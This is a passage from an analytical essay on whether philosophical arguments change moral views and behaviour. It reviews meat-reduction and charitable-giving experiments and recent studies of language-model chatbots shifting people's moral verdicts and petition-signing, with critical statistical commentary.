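The students could also be unusual. *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem* (Green, Smith and Mathur, 2025) pooled 35 papers that tested 112 ways of getting people to eat fewer animal products, with about 87,000 participants. It included only trials that randomly assigned people and measured what they ate at least a day after the attempt began. The average effect was 0.07 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.12).

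If each purchase is scored 1 when it contains meat and 0 when it doesn't, and half of purchases contain meat, the standard deviation is 0.5. An effect of 0.07 is then a fall of only 3.5 percentage points. The same conversion gives an effect of about 0.13 for the larger purchases in the 2020 Riverside experiment. The comparison is rough, because many trials measured something other than single purchases. It suggests that the philosophy class had a larger effect than average, but not a vastly larger one.

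Green's (2024) summary of the research, *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem*, reports that 95 of the 112 results were not statistically significant according to the original papers. This doesn't show that 95 methods failed, because most trials were far smaller than the roughly 6,400 people needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.07. Green thinks many of the methods probably work a little.

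Weaker studies tend to find larger effects. When Green and his colleagues added 22 studies that had narrowly missed their standards, the average effect rose to 0.20. But in rigorous trials published by animal charities, people on average ate slightly more meat after an appeal.

Attempts to reduce only red and processed meat had a larger effect (0.25). But someone who replaces beef with chicken hasn't done what Rachels asked. It takes many more chickens than cattle to produce the same amount of meat, and Green says a society-wide switch from beef to chicken would probably be a disaster for animal welfare. The Riverside experiments avoid this problem because the researchers counted poultry and seafood as meat, so a student who swapped a hamburger for a chicken sandwich would not have contributed to the fall.

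The average of 0.07 also doesn't measure how well philosophical arguments work, because it covers leaflets, videos, signs about the popularity of veggie burgers, changes to the order of a menu and training to resist tempting food. Even the trials classed as persuasion mostly used appeals to health, the environment or animal welfare, often in a pamphlet or short film. *Can we do useful meta analysis*, which covers two expert evaluations of the research, discusses whether pooling such different methods and measures is useful.

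Still, we should expect less from Rachels's essay outside the classroom. In the classroom, a captive audience discussed it for almost an hour with a trained teacher, in a place where vegetarian meals were easy to buy. Someone who reads the same argument on a leaflet has none of these advantages.

### Why opinions and purchases come apart

People who say that meat is wrong often eat it anyway. In the 2020 experiment, students' agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical correlated only weakly with the share of their later purchases that contained meat (−0.13), accounting for less than 2 per cent of the variation. Even their stated plans had a correlation of only −0.22 with their purchases.

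Poor measurement explains part of the gap. Students who made any larger purchases after the class made fewer than six each on average, and six meals are a crude record of someone's diet. But if half of the variation between students were due to chance, a perfect record would strengthen the correlation only from −0.13 to about −0.18, so most of the gap would remain.

The change in opinion could explain a fall of about 2.5 percentage points in meat purchases. In the 2023 experiment, agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical rose by 17 points, from 37 to 54 per cent. After the class, students who agreed bought meat in 35 per cent of their larger purchases, compared with 50 per cent for those who didn't agree. The estimate assumes that the extra 17 per cent of students all went from the higher rate to the lower one, so it is 17 per cent of the 15-point difference between the groups.

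They actually fell by about 9. The estimate of 2.5 is probably too low, because students who stayed on the same side of the question also became more critical of meat, and a single question is a poor measure of opinion. In one respect the estimate is too high, because some of the students who agreed had probably been eating less meat all along. Changes of verdict seem to explain only part of the change in behaviour, and some students changed what they bought without changing what they believed.

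Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest two ways the class could change what students eat without changing their answers on the questionnaire. A student who had long believed that factory farming is wrong might decide to have the vegetarian option at lunch the next day. Another might make no such plan but find ham less appetising after reading about pigs.

Other students accept the conclusion and still buy the burger. They may be weak-willed, or hungry and short of money. They may also think their purchases make no difference to any animal. In that case they reject the premise that links the shopper to the farm, a premise the questionnaire didn't ask about, and their conduct is consistent with their beliefs. Some of their agreement may also have been politeness, or Haidt's dual attitude, in which their old feelings about meat remain alongside the new judgment.

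People may find it easier to eat less meat when someone removes the practical obstacles. *Replacing meat with alternative plant-based products (RE-MAP)* describes a trial with just over a hundred people, half of whom received free meat substitutes and support in changing their habits. That half cut their meat consumption by 50% in four weeks. Four weeks after the help ended, they were still eating less meat than before the trial. People who join such a trial may already want to eat less meat, and the free food presumably helped, but no class on Rachels has had nearly as large an effect. The trial also made participants' opinions of eating less meat more favourable, so some people may come to accept a moral conclusion because they have already found that they can live with it.

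Ethics professors are the hardest case to explain because they have heard the arguments more often than anyone, yet report eating about as much meat as their colleagues. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that professors may have made any changes they were going to make when they first heard the arguments as students, or that, like most people, they may behave much as those around them do. A class can change a student's impression of what her peers eat, but professors who have lunch together every day already know what their colleagues eat.

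## Can an argument persuade people to give their money away?

Rachels asked people to give up a food they enjoy. If Singer's argument about poverty is sound, most people in rich countries are morally required to give up nearly everything they spend on luxuries. Researchers can easily test whether the argument persuades people by promising them money and seeing how much of it they give away after reading the argument.

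### The drowning child

Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, wrote about nine million refugees from East Bengal who were short of food, shelter and medical care. He imagined walking past a shallow pond and seeing a child drowning in it. He ought to wade in and pull the child out, because muddy clothes are insignificant compared with a death. The same reasoning applies to famine:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are very bad.
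2. If we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it.
3. By giving relief agencies the money we would have spent on luxuries, we can prevent such suffering and death without sacrificing anything morally significant.
4. Therefore, we ought to give that money away, and it is wrong not to.

Singer makes the counterintuitive claim that failing to give to famine relief is wrong. We usually treat giving as supererogatory, meaning good to do but not wrong to leave undone, so we don't condemn a man for buying a new coat when his old one is still warm. On Singer's view, the man has done something seriously wrong, much as if he had walked past the drowning child to keep his clothes clean.

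Singer considers two differences between the pond and the famine. One is distance, which he thinks affects how likely we are to help but not whether we ought to. The other is that millions of people could help the refugees. But if other people were standing around the pond doing nothing, we would still have to save the child. Someone might reply that £5 from everybody would be enough, so nobody owes more than £5. Singer answers that most people won't give their £5, so anyone who gives more will prevent more suffering.

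He also defends a stronger principle, which requires us to give until we would be sacrificing something of comparable moral importance. Because there is so much preventable suffering, he thinks this principle means we ought to work full time to relieve it. He admits that very few people will do everything they ought to, but insists that "the conclusion must stand, however strange it appears".

### Stories and arguments

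The first experiments suggested that arguments like Singer's don't make people more generous. *Engaging Charitable Giving* (Schwitzgebel, McVey and May, 2022) reports four experiments in which people read an argument for giving, a story about a child whose life had improved thanks to donations, both, or a control text, such as a passage from a physics textbook. In the first experiment, participants said how much of an imaginary $10 they would donate. In the other three, they had a one-in-ten chance of winning a real $10 and decided in advance how much of it to donate.

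*Narrative Stories Are More Effective Than Philosophical Arguments in Convincing Research Participants* (Schwitzgebel 2022) reproduces two of the texts. One is a story about Mamtha, a ten-year-old Indian girl whose family worked as slaves in a sand mine to pay off a debt, until a charity and local officials freed them. The other is an argument that sets out Singer's reasoning in seven numbered steps and concludes that it is morally wrong not to donate.

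Schwitzgebel and McVey (2018) published preliminary results from the first experiment with real money, which had about 900 participants. The control group gave an average of $3.97 out of $10, people who read the argument gave $4.17, and people who read the story gave $4.70. Those who read both gave $5.04, which was not significantly more than people gave after the story alone.

The story clearly increased giving, but the experiment is weak evidence that the story worked better than the argument. We estimate from the published figures that the argument increased giving by 21 cents, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of −38 to 79 cents. The story increased giving by 53 cents more than the argument did, with an interval of −5 cents to $1.10. So the argument may have had no effect, or it may have worked about as well as the story.

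The later experiments used more stories and more arguments. Across all four experiments, every story and some of the arguments increased giving, by about $1 on average. Schwitzgebel was surprised when arguments succeeded in the fourth, because they had failed consistently before.

Stories may work because they absorb people. Schwitzgebel and colleagues asked participants how moving and immersive they had found the text, and the answers seemed to explain the effect on giving. But this evidence is correlational, and generous people may be more easily moved by what they read.

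The story also gives people evidence that a donation can achieve something, since a charity really did free Mamtha's family, while the argument offers only an assertion that aid agencies are effective. The philosopher Matthew Lindauer, commenting on *Narrative Stories Are More Effective Than Philosophical Arguments in Convincing Research Participants*, worried that the argument could sound like scolding. It contrasts a donation with a fancy restaurant meal, for instance. Schwitzgebel agreed that the passages he and his colleagues had added to Singer's reasoning might have put people off.

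### An argument and a photograph

Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues had already tested a gentler version of Singer's argument in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior* (2020). They offered American adults a chance to win $100 and asked how much of it they would give to a charity that fights global poverty. One group first read about the drowning child, along with an evolutionary explanation of why we neglect children who are far away. Another saw a photograph of Aisha, a girl in Chad whom donations had helped. A control group saw no appeal. The analysis covered 975 people.

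People gave an average of $35.66 in the control group, $41.83 after the argument, and $45.51 after the photograph. Those who saw both gave an average of $43.94 or $47.40, depending on the order, and neither figure was significantly higher than the average for a single appeal.

The researchers describe the argument and the photograph as similarly effective, but the evidence for the argument is weaker. Its effect was statistically significant (p = 0.036) in a one-tailed test, which checks only for an increase in donations. A test that also checked for a decrease would have given a p-value of about 0.07. The difference between the argument and the photograph is also uncertain. By our calculation, the photograph could have raised anywhere from about $3 less to $10 more than the argument.

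It is also unclear whether the argument's reasoning had any effect. Both appeals opened with the same paragraph about malnourished and sick children and how aid agencies could help them with more money. The control group didn't read that paragraph, so it could account for the whole increase.

Lindauer and colleagues anticipate the objection that participants may have given more because they sensed that the researchers wanted them to. They reply that every charity appeal is a request, and that agreeing to this one could cost participants real money. That is a good answer for a fundraiser, but it doesn't show that the argument persuaded participants, who may have given because they were asked.

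### The argument contest

Schwitzgebel and Cushman wondered whether the early arguments had failed because they were badly written, so they offered a $1,000 prize for an argument that worked. The winner would keep half and choose a charity to receive the rest. The rules, published as *Philosophy Contest* (2019), limited entries to 500 words and banned named individuals, specific events, vivid descriptions of suffering and other attempts to arouse emotion.

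About 100 people entered. The organisers tested 20 entries on roughly 2,500 participants, then retested the best five on new participants, because an argument can finish near the top of 20 partly by luck. Schwitzgebel reports in Nautilus that people who read one of the five finalists gave between $3.32 and $3.98 out of $10, depending on the argument. A control group that read part of a science textbook gave $2.58. Each finalist did significantly better than the control text.

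Lindauer and Singer wrote the winning entry, which is about trachoma, an infection that slowly blinds people who catch it as children. They say that a $25 donation can prevent someone from going blind, then ask readers how much they would pay to save their own child's sight. Most people would pay $25,000 or more if they could afford it. They argue that the suffering of a child in a poor country must matter more than a thousandth as much as our own child's, so it is good to donate.

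Among the other finalists, Adriano Mannino compared keeping the $10 with pressing a button that pays you $10 and exposes four children to malaria. Julius Hege pointed out that ethicists, religions and the public widely agree that giving is good. The winner raised the most money, but the differences between the five finalists were small enough to be due to chance.

The table shows the average percentage of the possible bonus that people gave away in each experiment.

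| Experiment | Control | Argument | Story or photograph | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwitzgebel and McVey | 40% | 42% | 47% | 50% |
| Lindauer and colleagues | 36% | 42% | 46% | 44–47% |
| Contest, final round | 26% | 33–40% | – | – |

We can compare figures only within a row, because the experiments used different bonuses and control conditions. The contest also took place during the COVID-19 pandemic. In the contest's first round, 26 per cent of participants said they were in moderate or significant financial hardship, which may explain why the control group gave so little.

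### What the best of 90 arguments had in common

*Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving* (Brodie, Schwitzgebel and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies. In the first, 2,161 people read either a control text or one of five promising arguments. Those who read an argument had more positive attitudes to giving and donated about $1 more of a possible $10. This study appears to be the final round of the contest, since it has the same design and almost exactly the same sample size, so we shouldn't count it as a separate success.

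The second study was new. The researchers collected 90 arguments, coded them for features such as whether they mentioned religion, and gave one argument to each of 8,982 people. Arguments were more effective if they mentioned children, described what a donation would achieve, or emphasised that a small sum could do a lot of good. Features that were less predictive of giving included:

- answers to counterarguments
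- the equal worth of persons
- the reader's own good fortune
- religion or expert authority
- the reader's self-interest

These results don't show what would happen if someone added a mention of a child to an argument that lacked one. The contestants wrote whatever they liked, so an argument that mentioned children might also have been clearer or included better facts. A simple comparison can also mislead when few arguments share a feature. Readers of the four arguments that appealed to equality gave an average of $3.99, while readers of the others gave $3.39, but the equal worth of persons was among the weaker predictors in the full analysis.

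The best argument of the 90 raised an average of $4.88, about $1.50 more than the rest. Only about 100 people read each argument, so even if all 90 had been equally effective, we would expect the top one to be about 75 cents above average by chance. The best argument was probably better than most, but by less than $1.50.

The argument was also misleading. Its author, Alex Garinther, adapted Lindauer's drowning-child appeal and added that $5 could save a life by providing a mosquito net. But most nets don't save a life. Lindauer and colleagues cite an estimate that preventing one death from malaria costs about $3,340. Some readers may therefore have given more because the argument led them to expect their money to save hundreds of times more lives than it would.

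Everyone in the second study read an argument, so the study can't show how much the 90 arguments raised donations overall. The researchers also coded what each argument mentioned, but not how well its reasons supported its conclusion. To find out whether better reasoning raises more money, they could ask independent philosophers to rate each argument's strength, then check whether the ratings predict donations after controlling for the arguments' facts and emotional content.

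### Does the winning argument work through reasoning or feeling?

The trachoma argument starts from what a parent would pay to save her own child's sight. Suppose she would pay $25,000. If a stranger's child matters at least a thousandth as much to her, then saving that child's sight should be worth at least $25 to her, which is roughly what it costs. She could reject Singer's view that distance is morally irrelevant, think her own child matters 900 times as much as a stranger's, and still have a reason to donate. She might reply that she would spend the $25,000 out of love, so the sum doesn't measure how much her child's suffering matters morally, but she would then need another reason to keep the $25.

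The entry also contains no story or named victim. Hege's argument relies on how many people agree that giving is good, and doesn't prompt readers to think of their own families. It raised donations too, which suggests that an argument can be effective without bringing a loved one to mind.

But it is hard to think about what you would pay to save your child's sight without picturing your child going blind. The contest rules prohibited telling readers to imagine their own child starving, and Lindauer and Singer's question comes close to that. The study of 90 arguments found that mentioning children predicted giving, while answering counterarguments and discussing the equal worth of persons were weaker predictors. If readers were mainly following the reasoning, we might expect those two features to matter more.

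Another possibility is that the price persuaded people, as facts about farming might persuade a meat-eater. Someone who already believed she should help when it costs little would have a new reason to give after learning that $25 can prevent blindness.

Reasoning and feeling may also work together. Schwitzgebel compares arguments like this to a method he finds in the ancient Chinese philosopher Mengzi, in which we start from the concern we already feel for people close to us, then notice that distant people are like them in the ways that matter. We feel how bad blindness is for a child, and by reasoning we extend that judgment to a stranger. A graduate student found that six of the 90 arguments followed this pattern. Readers of those six gave an average of $3.85, compared with $3.38 for readers of the others, but six arguments are too few to show that the pattern caused the difference.

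On balance, the evidence suggests the facts and feelings in these arguments have more effect than the reasoning, though nobody has tested this directly. A researcher could give everyone the same facts about trachoma, ask only some of them what they would pay to save their own child, and show only some of those people the comparison with a stranger's child. If the question alone raised donations, the effect would probably come from feeling, but if donations rose only when people also read the comparison, the reasoning would matter.

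### Did anyone accept that failing to give is wrong?

None of these experiments shows that people came to accept Singer's demanding conclusion. Most didn't measure this. Schwitzgebel and McVey's attitude questions included whether it is morally good to give to charities that help people in extreme poverty, an idea hardly anyone finds repellent. The conclusion of the contest's winning argument is also only that giving is good.

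Lindauer and colleagues came closer by asking people whether they had a moral responsibility to help children in severe poverty. The average rating was 3.34 among people who had read the argument and 3.28 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The argument may have increased donations without changing anyone's view of their duties. But the result is also consistent with a small change of view, about as large in standard deviations as the effect on donations.

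*Demanding the Morally Demanding* (Grodeck and Schoenegger, 2022) tested whether stating a morally demanding conclusion affects how much people give. In two experiments with 2,500 and 1,200 people, some participants read a moral argument for donating, and others read the same argument with a statement that they were morally obligated to give. The argument increased the total donated by about half in the first experiment and by 43 per cent in the second. Adding the statement made no detectable difference in either experiment.

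People may have paid little attention to that statement because it was very short compared with the argument. They may also have rejected it and donated for the other reasons, or already inferred it from the argument. People who had read the argument said they felt more obligated to give than the control group did, which is the best evidence that any of these arguments changed people's sense of duty. But someone can feel obligated to donate part of a £1 bonus without thinking it wrong to spend her salary on holidays. Participants also rated how likely they were ever to pledge 10 per cent of their income to charity, and the average answer was only 2 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5.

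*Moral suasion and charitable giving* (Balafoutas and Rezaei, 2022) found that messages from another participant raised the donation rate, whether they appealed to consequences or to duty. But people can give a little in response to an appeal to duty without accepting that giving nothing would have been wrong.

The sums in these experiments are also tiny compared with what Singer asks for. Donating an extra dollar from a one in ten chance of winning $10 costs 10 cents on average. The average increase doesn't show how many people changed their minds. In the contest, the finalists raised the average donation by about $1.10, which could mean that everyone gave slightly more or that about one person in nine went from giving nothing to giving the full $10. A person might also give the full $10 out of generosity without accepting a duty to give, or accept Singer's principle but keep the money because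 she is too poor for it to apply to her.

Some people have accepted a demanding version of the argument. Lindauer and colleagues point to effective altruism, a movement inspired by Singer's work whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and time. The movement shows that people can be persuaded to give a lot, but not how often the argument persuades its readers. Members may have been unusually generous before they joined, and meeting others who give could influence them as much as the reasoning does.

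A brief lesson doesn't seem to persuade most students to give their money away. Schwitzgebel and McVey report that teaching Singer's argument in philosophy classes seemed to make little difference to students' attitudes to charity, though the classes on meat did change students' opinions. To find out whether an argument can do more, researchers could ask people before and after reading it whether it is wrong not to give when you can easily afford to, then track their donations for a year.

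## Do conversations with language models change moral verdicts?

The charity experiments gave every reader the same few paragraphs, so someone who doubted a premise couldn't raise the doubt and get an answer. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can respond to each person's objection. If people reject repellent conclusions because nobody has dealt with their particular doubts, a conversation should persuade them better than an essay does.

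### A utilitarian chatbot and a deontological one

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, used OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o to set up two chatbots, one defending utilitarian verdicts and the other deontological ones. In the first of two preregistered studies, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots, chosen at random, and gave a new verdict after each discussion. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone again. The discussions were short, about two and a half exchanges per dilemma.

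To measure the effect, the researchers needed to separate two possible reasons for refusing to smother the crying baby. A person may be following a rule against killing, or she may give little weight to the lives of the other people in the cellar. If we only count refusals, each one makes her look both more deontological and less utilitarian.

Process dissociation, which the psychologists Conway and Gawronski applied to moral dilemmas in 2013, avoids this by using two kinds of dilemma. In an incongruent dilemma, such as the crying baby, harming someone breaks the rule but leads to the better outcome. In a congruent dilemma, the harm outweighs the benefit, so the rule and the consequences both favour refusing. The crying-baby case would be congruent if the soldiers only wanted the villagers' food.

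The method assumes that a person judges by consequences with probability U, her utilitarian inclination. When she doesn't, she follows the rule against harm with probability D, her deontological inclination. If neither applies, she accepts the harm. The probability that she rejects the harm is then:

- in congruent dilemmas, U + (1 − U) × D
- in incongruent dilemmas, (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the incongruent probability from the congruent one leaves U, and dividing the incongruent one by 1 − U leaves D:

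U = P(reject, congruent) − P(reject, incongruent)

D = P(reject, incongruent) / (1 − U)

Suppose a woman rejects the harm in 8 of the 10 congruent dilemmas and 6 of the 10 incongruent ones. Her U is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and her D is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. The table shows three ways she might change.

| | Rejects, congruent | Rejects, incongruent | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
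| Gives consequences more weight | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Gives the rule more weight | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| Accepts harm more readily in general | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.20 | 0.38 |

When she gives consequences more weight, her utilitarian inclination triples and her deontological inclination (D) doesn't change. D covers only the cases that consequences haven't already decided, and she still refuses in three-quarters of those. But there are now fewer such cases, so she follows the rule against harm less often, and an unchanged D doesn't mean that her verdicts are as deontological as before.

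The person in the last row has only become readier to say yes. She accepts as many incongruent harms as the woman who gives consequences more weight, but her own U doesn't rise, so the method can distinguish the two changes.

The participants changed in much the same way as the woman in the example. The next table gives their average scores. Lyu and colleagues appear to have standardised these, so 0 is roughly the average across all participants and all three sessions, and a difference of 1 is about one standard deviation.

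| Chatbot | Inclination | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Utilitarian | Deontological | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Deontological | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Deontological | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |

Each chatbot raised the inclination it argued for and had little effect on the other inclination. Just after the conversations, the two groups differed in utilitarian inclination by d = 0.98, and two weeks later they still differed by 0.73. These effects are large compared with any that written arguments had in the incest experiments.

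Participants said only whether each act was appropriate, so their scores could change only if they reversed some of their verdicts. The standardised scores don't show how many. If the raw utilitarian scores had a standard deviation of 0.25, for example, and verdicts on the congruent dilemmas stayed the same, the rise of 0.84 standard deviations would mean that people who talked to the utilitarian chatbot accepted, on average, about two more of the ten incongruent harms than before.

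Some of those verdicts were probably counterintuitive, since the utilitarian chatbot defended harming someone for a better outcome, as in the argument for pushing the man. But the scores combine all the dilemmas, and Pereira's replication showed that dilemmas like these vary a good deal in how many people reject the harm. People may have shifted mainly on the cases they already disagreed about.

### New convictions or remembered answers?

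The first study compared two chatbots with each other but had no neutral chatbot. Both groups chatted and were tested repeatedly, so neither factor can explain why they ended up so far apart. But we can't tell how far either chatbot moved people compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

Lyu and colleagues take the two-week result as a sign that people had internalised the arguments, but the participants judged the same 20 dilemmas in all three sessions. Someone who had decided, after some discussion, that smothering the baby was appropriate might well remember that answer two weeks later and repeat it to be consistent. Such a dilemma is hard to forget, although the researchers consider two weeks long enough to limit this effect.

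The last session would have been a better test if it had used new dilemmas, because someone who has really come to give consequences more weight should also do so in a case she has never discussed. Participants also had plenty of opportunity to work out which verdicts the chatbot was arguing for, since it had pressed the same kind of argument 20 times.

The researchers also suggest that utilitarian inclination lasts longer than deontological inclination. Between the second and third sessions, the target score fell by 0.23 in the deontological group and by 0.16 in the utilitarian group. Only the deontological group's fall was statistically significant, but the two falls are too similar to give us much reason to think that either change lasts longer.

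### From dilemmas to policies

In their second study, Lyu and colleagues randomly assigned 274 Americans to discuss the dilemmas with the utilitarian chatbot, discuss them with the deontological chatbot, or judge them alone. The utilitarian chatbot again raised utilitarian inclination (d = 0.67 against the control group) and left deontological inclination about the same. The deontological chatbot raised deontological inclination (d = 0.77), and this time it also clearly lowered utilitarian inclination (d = −0.75).

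The control group had no conversation, so these differences might come partly from the chatbot groups spending longer on each dilemma. In the experiments by Ng and colleagues, people who thought about reasons became more sensitive to moral norms. That might explain part of the deontological chatbot's effect, but it can't explain the utilitarian chatbot's effect.

Everyone then rated 11 policies, imagining that their local government was considering them. The policies included compulsory vaccination, a near-total ban on private guns, free choice on abortion and the torture of terrorists. The chatbots had not discussed any policies. The researchers estimated each chatbot's indirect effect, which is its effect on a moral inclination multiplied by the association between that inclination and the policy rating. The deontological chatbot's indirect effect through deontological inclination was to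 reduce agreement with 10 of the 11 policies by about 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, and to reduce the intention to vote for all 11. The utilitarian chatbot had no significant indirect effect on any of them through utilitarian inclination.

It is odd that one moral outlook goes with opposition to both abortion rights and torture. Lyu and colleagues suggest that supporting a new policy feels like taking action, and that people with a strong deontological inclination would rather do nothing than risk doing wrong. The pattern may also come from how the inclination is measured. Process dissociation can't distinguish respect for a rule from a general reluctance to intervene, so a person who tends to say no will get a high deontological score and also oppose new policies.

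Indirect effects are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers randomly assigned people to chatbots but not to moral inclinations, so something else could explain why deontological people disliked the policies. An indirect effect can also be negative even if people who talked to the chatbot and people who didn't rated the policies the same on average. And most of these policies are matters of ordinary political dispute, so opposing them isn't a counterintuitive conclusion.

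### A chatbot that opposed each person's first answer

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong. Participants rated eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly. In another, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes, then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the conversation was about the act itself. For the other four, it was about something harmless, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 participants rated all eight acts once more.

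When the conversation was about the act, the chatbot argued against the participant's first rating. It argued for leniency if the rating was above the midpoint of 5, for strictness if it was below, and for one of the two at random if it was exactly 5.

After the conversation, people judged acts they had first considered very wrong to be slightly less wrong. The average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 immediately afterwards and was 6.81 two weeks later. In the other direction, among the 26 people with results for both, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. Acts the chatbot hadn't discussed averaged 5.58, 5.55 and 5.38 at the same three points.

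Teng and colleagues report a Cohen's d of about 1 for the fall from 7.48 to 6.81, which seems very large for two-thirds of a point on a nine-point scale. The d is inflated because this group contains mostly ratings above 5, and leaving out the low ratings shrinks the standard deviation (0.69 at the start, compared with 1.23 for the control acts).

The fall also implies few reversals, because 6.81 is still well on the "immoral" side of the scale. If people's average ratings at two weeks followed a bell curve with the published mean and standard deviation (1.2), about 7 per cent of people, or about 3 of the 47, would have an average below the midpoint. Ratings of single acts vary more than averages do. If their standard deviation were 2, about 12 per cent of them would be 4 or lower. These figures are only illustrative, and the chatbot wouldn't have caused every reversal, because ratings also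 change without any argument. In the British study of sacrificial dilemmas, about 14 per cent of ratings crossed the midpoint this way within a week or so.

The conclusions weren't counterintuitive either. Each person heard a case against her own verdict, but the researchers chose acts that people find only moderately wrong. In a pilot with 42 people, the average ratings of the eight acts ranged from 4.57 to 4.90.

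### Would the ratings have drifted back anyway?

The chatbot argued for lower ratings when the first rating was high and for higher ratings when it was low, so some of the change may have been regression to the mean rather than an effect of the conversation. A very high rating is often high partly by chance. The person may have been in a bad mood, or pressed 9 when she could as easily have pressed 7. The same chance is unlikely to recur when she rates the act again, so her second rating will tend to be closer to the average even if the conversation had no effect. Low ratings tend to rise for the same reason.

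The expected size of this drift depends on the correlation between first and second ratings, r:

expected fall = (1 − r) × (first rating − overall average)

We don't know r for these acts over two weeks. If it was 0.66, as it was for the British dilemmas, and the average first rating was about 6, as it was in the Hong Kong experiment, then ratings that started at 7.48 should fall by about 0.34 × 1.48, or 0.5 points, even if nobody mentions the acts again. The observed fall was 0.67 points.

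Teng and colleagues anticipated the problem and divided the control acts into those first rated above 5 and those first rated below it. During the five-minute conversation, neither set of control ratings changed significantly, while the ratings of the acts discussed did. This is reasonable evidence of an immediate effect, though the effect for leniency was only just significant (p = 0.045). There is little regression to the mean over five minutes, presumably because people remember the number they just gave.

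The two-week check is less convincing. Between the second and third sessions, ratings of control acts that were first rated above 5 fell significantly, while ratings of the acts the chatbot had defended stayed about the same. The researchers take this to show that the persuasion lasted. But the same pattern could appear even if the conversation made no difference after two weeks. For example, ratings of the control acts could go from 7.5 to 7.5 to 6.8, while ratings of the defended acts went from 7.5 to 7.0 to 6.8. To tell whether the persuasion lasted, we would need to compare the change from first to last rating in both sets, which the paper doesn't report.

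A second analysis has a similar flaw. The researchers combined both directions into a persuasion index, which counted any movement in the direction the chatbot had argued for as positive. High ratings that drifted down and low ratings that drifted up both counted as successes. For the control acts, the index was the percentage change, so upward and downward drift could cancel out. Regression to the mean would therefore make the chatbot look persuasive even if its arguments had no effect.

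Participants who had become more lenient also didn't want significantly less punishment for the people in the stories, either straight away or two weeks later. We might expect a real change of moral view to reduce the punishment they wanted, though the two results are consistent. A future experiment could resolve most of this uncertainty by randomly choosing which way the chatbot argues, instead of basing it on the participant's first answer.

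### Talking about meat

Karakaş and Jaeger (2025), in *Changes in attitudes toward meat consumption*, asked 101 people about meat before and after a brief conversation with ChatGPT-4o. Afterwards, participants were less committed to eating meat. They also believed less strongly that eating it is necessary and natural, but their beliefs that it is normal and nice did not weaken.

This is roughly what we would expect if the conversation worked by supplying facts. Whether people need meat is largely a question about nutrition, and it bears on Rachels's premise that we could easily nourish ourselves without factory-farmed animals. Facts about nutrition won't make meat taste worse. None of these four beliefs is a judgment about whether the taste of meat justifies the animals' suffering.

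The study had no control group. The second set of questions also followed a conversation on the same topic, so participants had a strong hint about what the researchers were looking for. Karakaş and Jaeger call the evidence preliminary. The conclusion that we shouldn't eat meat is mildly counterintuitive, as it was for the students at Riverside, and people can become less committed to eating meat without accepting that conclusion.

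### Petitions

Unlike these experiments, which all measured what people said, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured what people did. In two preregistered experiments, 14,779 British adults talked to a language model for about seven minutes. The model either tried to persuade them to sign a real petition or, in the control group, discussed a neutral topic such as recycling. To sign, participants then had to enter their name and email address on a separate web page.

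The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, people also gave the organisation behind the petition about 8p more from a bonus that ranged from 50p to £4. The experiments had far bigger samples than Lyu's or Teng's, and signing with a real name is harder to dismiss as politeness.

But most of the petitions were for causes that don't repel people, such as protecting trees, reducing child poverty, ending the suffering of mother pigs and lowering the risk of nuclear war. A few causes were more divisive, such as letting asylum seekers work, but even for these the conversation changed behaviour most among people who already supported the petition, by giving them an occasion to act on their view. It changed attitudes mainly among people who weren't yet supporters, and in the second experiment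 the average change in support for the petition was only 0.15 standard deviations.

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared versions of the conversation and found that the ones that changed attitudes most were different from the ones that produced the most signatures. In the second experiment, giving people facts and evidence about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes. It was the least effective of eight approaches at getting them to sign, though it still raised signing by 16 points.

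Across the versions, the correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signing was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second. With only 15 versions in the first experiment and 8 in the second, a rough calculation gives 95 per cent confidence intervals of −0.47 to 0.55 and −0.60 to 0.79. The relationship could therefore be fairly strong, and the data do not establish the researchers' claim that the two effects are uncorrelated.

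Even so, the result fits what happened in the classes on meat, where some students pledged to avoid factory-farmed meat without agreeing that eating it is unethical. If a chatbot gets someone to sign a petition about pigs, we shouldn't infer that it has changed her moral verdict on eating pork.

### Language models against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skilled humans can persuade as well as chatbots, using four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers. The best could win £1,000 bonuses. All the conversations were by text, and the researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking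 to a person or a machine.

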